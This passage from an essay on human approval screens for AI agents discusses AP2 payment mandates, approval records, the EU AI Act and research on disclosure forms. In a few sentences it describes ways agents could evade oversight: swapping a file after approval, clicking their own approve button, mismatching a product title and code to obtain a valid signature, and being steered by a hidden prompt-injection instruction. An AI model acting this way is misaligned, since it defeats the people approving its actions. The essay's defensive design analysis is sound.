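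The last two resemble Mistral's "Always allow" button but are much narrower, because they apply only to a payee the customer has already approved.

Banks can also skip the check for payments that their software rates as low-risk, but only while their measured fraud rate stays below a ceiling. For card payments, the ceiling is 0.13% for payments up to €100 and 0.01% for payments up to €500. A company could likewise drop the approval request for a type of agent action only while audits show few bad past actions of that type.

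### The same rule for report.csv

In *What proof of human presence must mean when AI agents ask for approval*, Gervais applies Article 5 to an agent about to send a confidential customer file to an outside adviser. The screen should name the file, the recipient and the access the recipient will get, and a change to any of them should require a new decision.

This would stop an agent that swapped the file after the approval, as the exact binding in Hossain and colleagues' ledger does. It wouldn't help with the supplier invoices, because the raw rows were already in report.csv when the agent asked for approval. Like the doctored bill, that request needs a further field chosen to expose the problem. "Contents: individual invoices" would expose it, and would work better next to the words "summary totals only", because a reviewer who didn't write the instruction may not know what the field should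 say.

### One purchase under the Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as a common way for agents to pay on a person's behalf. It relies on mandates, which are signed digital statements of what the user has authorised. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers what the agent may pay and goes to the companies that handle the money. Either can be open, setting limits, or closed, covering one specific purchase.

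AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample data for a pair of shoes. If the user is away when the agent pays, the purchase works like this:

1. The user asks the agent to buy SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold sneakers in a women's size 9 for no more than $200.
2. The agent drafts two open mandates. One allows a single pair from Demo Merchant, and the other allows a payment of up to $200 to that shop. Both contain the agent's cryptographic key, so that no other agent can use them, and both expire after an hour.
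3. A "trusted surface", such as a wallet app, shows the user the mandates, confirms her identity and signs them.
4. The agent fills a cart. The merchant signs the checkout, which lists the shoes, the $199 price, standard shipping and 30-day returns.
5. The agent signs closed mandates for that checkout. They contain a hash, a short code computed from the checkout that changes if anyone alters a detail.
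6. The company that holds the user's card details checks that the price and the shop are within her limits, then releases a payment token.
7. The merchant checks the closed mandate against its cart and the user's limits, and its payment processor checks the token.
8. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

If the user is present, the merchant signs the checkout first, and then the user approves the exact purchase. This extends dynamic linking to cover the goods. An open mandate gives the user less control, because she approves a range of possible purchases.

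AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* doesn't allow a language model to run the trusted surface and requires ordinary software to do all the checking. It assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker. That seems a sound basis for an approval screen.

The agent still drafts the open mandates, however. In the sample data, the shoe's readable title is "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold", and the size appears only in a long product code. The merchant's check compares the code, not the title. An agent could pair the same title with the code for a men's size 12 and get a valid signature for the wrong shoes, unless the trusted surface looked up the code itself.

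The fields can also understate what the user is agreeing to. An open payment mandate can allow repeat payments, for example monthly and up to 12 times. If the limit is $200 per payment, the user has authorised up to $2,400 unless she also sets a total budget, so a screen that showed only "$200" would be accurate but misleading.

Mandates limit the damage from a bad purchase, but they don't ensure that the agent buys well. A hidden instruction on a web page could still steer the agent to poor shoes or an expensive shop, as long as the purchase stayed within the mandate's limits. The signed records would show what the user authorised, but the specification leaves it to others to handle disputes.

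AP2 is still at an early stage. Google has given it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for authentication standards, which is using it and Mastercard's work to develop payment specifications. The software company Lumar's guide *AP2* described adoption in July 2026 as "early pilots". *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments*, published by The Paypers, reports a live test of Mastercard's related system in which an agent bought a cup of coffee.

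### What an approval record should contain

Most agent actions aren't purchases, and several proposals from autumn 2026 try to specify a record that would suit those actions too. In *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky imagines an employee who approves an order for machinery. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet that increases the quantity and changes the delivery address. Tsipursky wants the earlier approval to lapse and the record to identify the agent, its permitted scope, the person who decided and the version of the transaction shown on the screen.

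Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes an employee who asks an agent for access to a dashboard. Her confirmation covers one request for viewing access and expires if the agent doesn't use it. What she saw when she confirmed is recorded.

For report.csv, a record along these lines might contain:

- **Action:** send this version of report.csv to the auditor's address
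- **Limits:** one message, with no other attachments
- **Expiry:** ten minutes after approval
- **Displayed:** the full text of the screen, including the user's instruction and the first rows of the file

The last entry makes the record much fairer to the reviewer. After the raw rows leak, a log containing only "approved by user" makes the leak look like the reviewer's fault. If the record also shows that the screen displayed only "Send report.csv to the auditor?", readers can see that the fault is mostly in the screen. A company that keeps such records can also calculate the unsafe approval rate for each version of a screen.

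iProov, a face-recognition company, already offers a service that does some of this. It shows a named person the exact action, checks that a live human is present, and issues an approval that works once. If the amount or destination changes, the service blocks the action. This protects well against an agent that clicks its own approve button, but as Gervais points out, no such process can prove that the person understood the decision or made it wisely.

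There is no agreed format for approval records yet. HARP, another specification that ties signed decisions to the exact item approved, is still a draft. A proposal by Schrock lists nine other drafts with a place for this kind of evidence. A standard record would help investigators, but it wouldn't settle which facts the reviewer needs, because even an approval based on a one-line prompt can be perfectly recorded.

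### What the EU AI Act requires

Payment law requires that a person be shown two facts before approving a payment. The EU's AI Act covers a much wider range of decisions, and it mostly describes what people should be able to do.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

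Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and to come with instructions covering matters including its accuracy, known risks and arrangements for human oversight. These required contents belong in the system's manual, not in a briefing for each decision.

Neither article specifies what an overseer should see before approving a particular action. The closest rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. In most cases, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but the rule doesn't specify what they must see. Like the key-information requirement for research consent, the Act sets an aim and leaves most of the wording to others.

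This is reasonable for a law that covers both job applications and medical devices, because no short list of facts would suit both. But it makes the duty hard to enforce. A company could give its overseers a full log that nobody has time to read, then argue that the overseers were able to understand the system.

The requirements also don't apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a law in force since July 2026 postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, credit and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be covered, but one that reconciles invoices probably wouldn't.

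### The case against standard forms

Law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandatory disclosure usually fails and that better forms won't fix it. For a disclosure to improve a decision, lawmakers have to choose the right facts, companies have to present them properly, and readers have to notice, understand and use them. If any of them fails, the disclosure can be useless.

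They separate two problems with quantity. A single form can contain too much, which is information overload, and people can meet too many forms to attend to them all, even if each is short. Shortening one form solves only the first problem. The second is close to habituation, and it is the more serious objection to standardized briefings for agents. Five well-chosen fields are easy to read once, but someone who receives 200 requests a day would have to read 1,000 fields.

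Ben-Shahar and Schneider also doubt that shortening the description of a complicated choice makes the choice simple. A brief mortgage form either omits terms that matter or relies on concepts the borrower doesn't know. Similarly, "Risk: medium" is easy to read but doesn't help a reviewer much in deciding whether to approve an action.

Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton tested simpler privacy notices in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016). They asked roughly a thousand people intimate questions about their sexual behaviour and varied the format of the privacy notice. Some notices followed the usual advice on clear writing and layout, and others summarised the main points in a warning label. Neither had much effect on what people understood, how much they revealed or what rights they expected. Because comprehension barely changed, it is more likely that most people hardly read the label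 than that they understood it and didn't mind.

Security prompts have had a similar problem. Gervais notes that the US standards agency NIST no longer accepts a login method in which users compare two codes and then press "approve", because they may approve without comparing. An approval form could hardly be shorter. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that a NIST official also warned of "consent exhaustion" from agents' requests.

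### Forms that helped

Other fixed formats have made a large difference. *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms* (Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch, 2009) reports two trials that replaced the small print in drug advertisements with a standard table of benefits and side effects. In the first, 231 adults saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs, and 68% of those given the table said they would take the more effective one, compared with 31% of those given the ordinary advertisements. In the second, 72% of people given the table could say how much a statin reduced the risk it targets, compared with 9% of the others.

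Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse tested different ways of presenting loan information to a payday lender's customers in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing* (2011). The most effective version added up the fees in dollars for someone who kept renewing the loan and compared them with the cost of a credit card. Borrowing fell by about 11% over the next four months. The drop was modest, but these customers needed money and had already decided to borrow it.

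In a study of 764 people, *Standardizing Privacy Notices* (2010), Patrick Kelley and colleagues found that people also located information faster and more accurately in standardized privacy notices than in ordinary policies. The researchers asked people to look for particular facts, whereas Ben-Shahar and Chilton's participants came to answer a survey and could ignore the notice. A good format helps people who are already looking for information, but it may not get others to read the notice.

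The drug table and the loan comparison also gave readers a number that was directly relevant to their choice and that they would otherwise have had to calculate, rather than shortening the old text. A total of $2,400 for a repeating mandate would do the same, as would "339 individual invoices" for report.csv.

No participants in these studies were asked to make hundreds of decisions, so the results don't answer the objection about the number of forms. They support a standardized briefing for a few important approvals, after software has handled the routine ones.

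### Which actions fit a form

A form works best when a few values almost fully define the action. The table gives examples and, for each value, a source other than the agent.

| Action | Useful fields | Who can fill them in | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer | Amount, payee | The bank | Whether the payee is honest |
| Purchase | Item, total cost, shop, return terms | The merchant | Whether there was a better offer |
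| Access to a dashboard | Person, dashboard, level of access, end date | The application that grants access | Whether the person should have it |
| Deleting files | Folder, number of files, whether a backup exists | The file system | Whether anyone needs them |
| Sending a file | Recipient, file, type of contents | The email system and a program that reads the file | Whether the contents suit the purpose |
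| Adding 4,000 lines of code | Files changed, tests run | The code repository | Most of what the code does |

The first three suit a standard form well because the user usually knows what the values should be, and the system that carries out the action can enforce them. Deletion is suitable if the form includes information about the backup, so the reviewer can judge how bad a mistake would be.

A fixed form is harder to design for sending a file, because the important fact may concern the file's contents or history. If a company knows which mistakes to look for, it can add a field for each, such as "contains individual invoices" or "contains bank details". The form will still miss problems that nobody anticipated, so it should also include the user's instruction word for word and a link to the file, to give the reviewer a chance to notice them.

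A form can't do much for a reply to an angry customer, because the exact wording matters and the reviewer needs to read the reply itself. It can't do much for the code either, where "Tests run: 212" could give the same false confidence as a green tick. Smaller changes or a critic would help more there.

The agent should fill in as little of the form as possible. Gervais suggests taking the critical details from the same description of the action that the software will enforce, which would also prevent the mismatch between the shoe's title and its code. Merchants want the sale, so the fields they fill in also call for some scepticism, but a signed price and returns policy at least commit them to what they wrote. Software should copy the user's limits directly from the user's input, so that the agent doesn't paraphrase them.

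The agent can still have a comment box, labelled as its own account, where it can mention doubts that no log contains. But approval shouldn't depend on the comment, and a field that no other system can fill in should be marked "not checked" instead of repeating the agent's answer.
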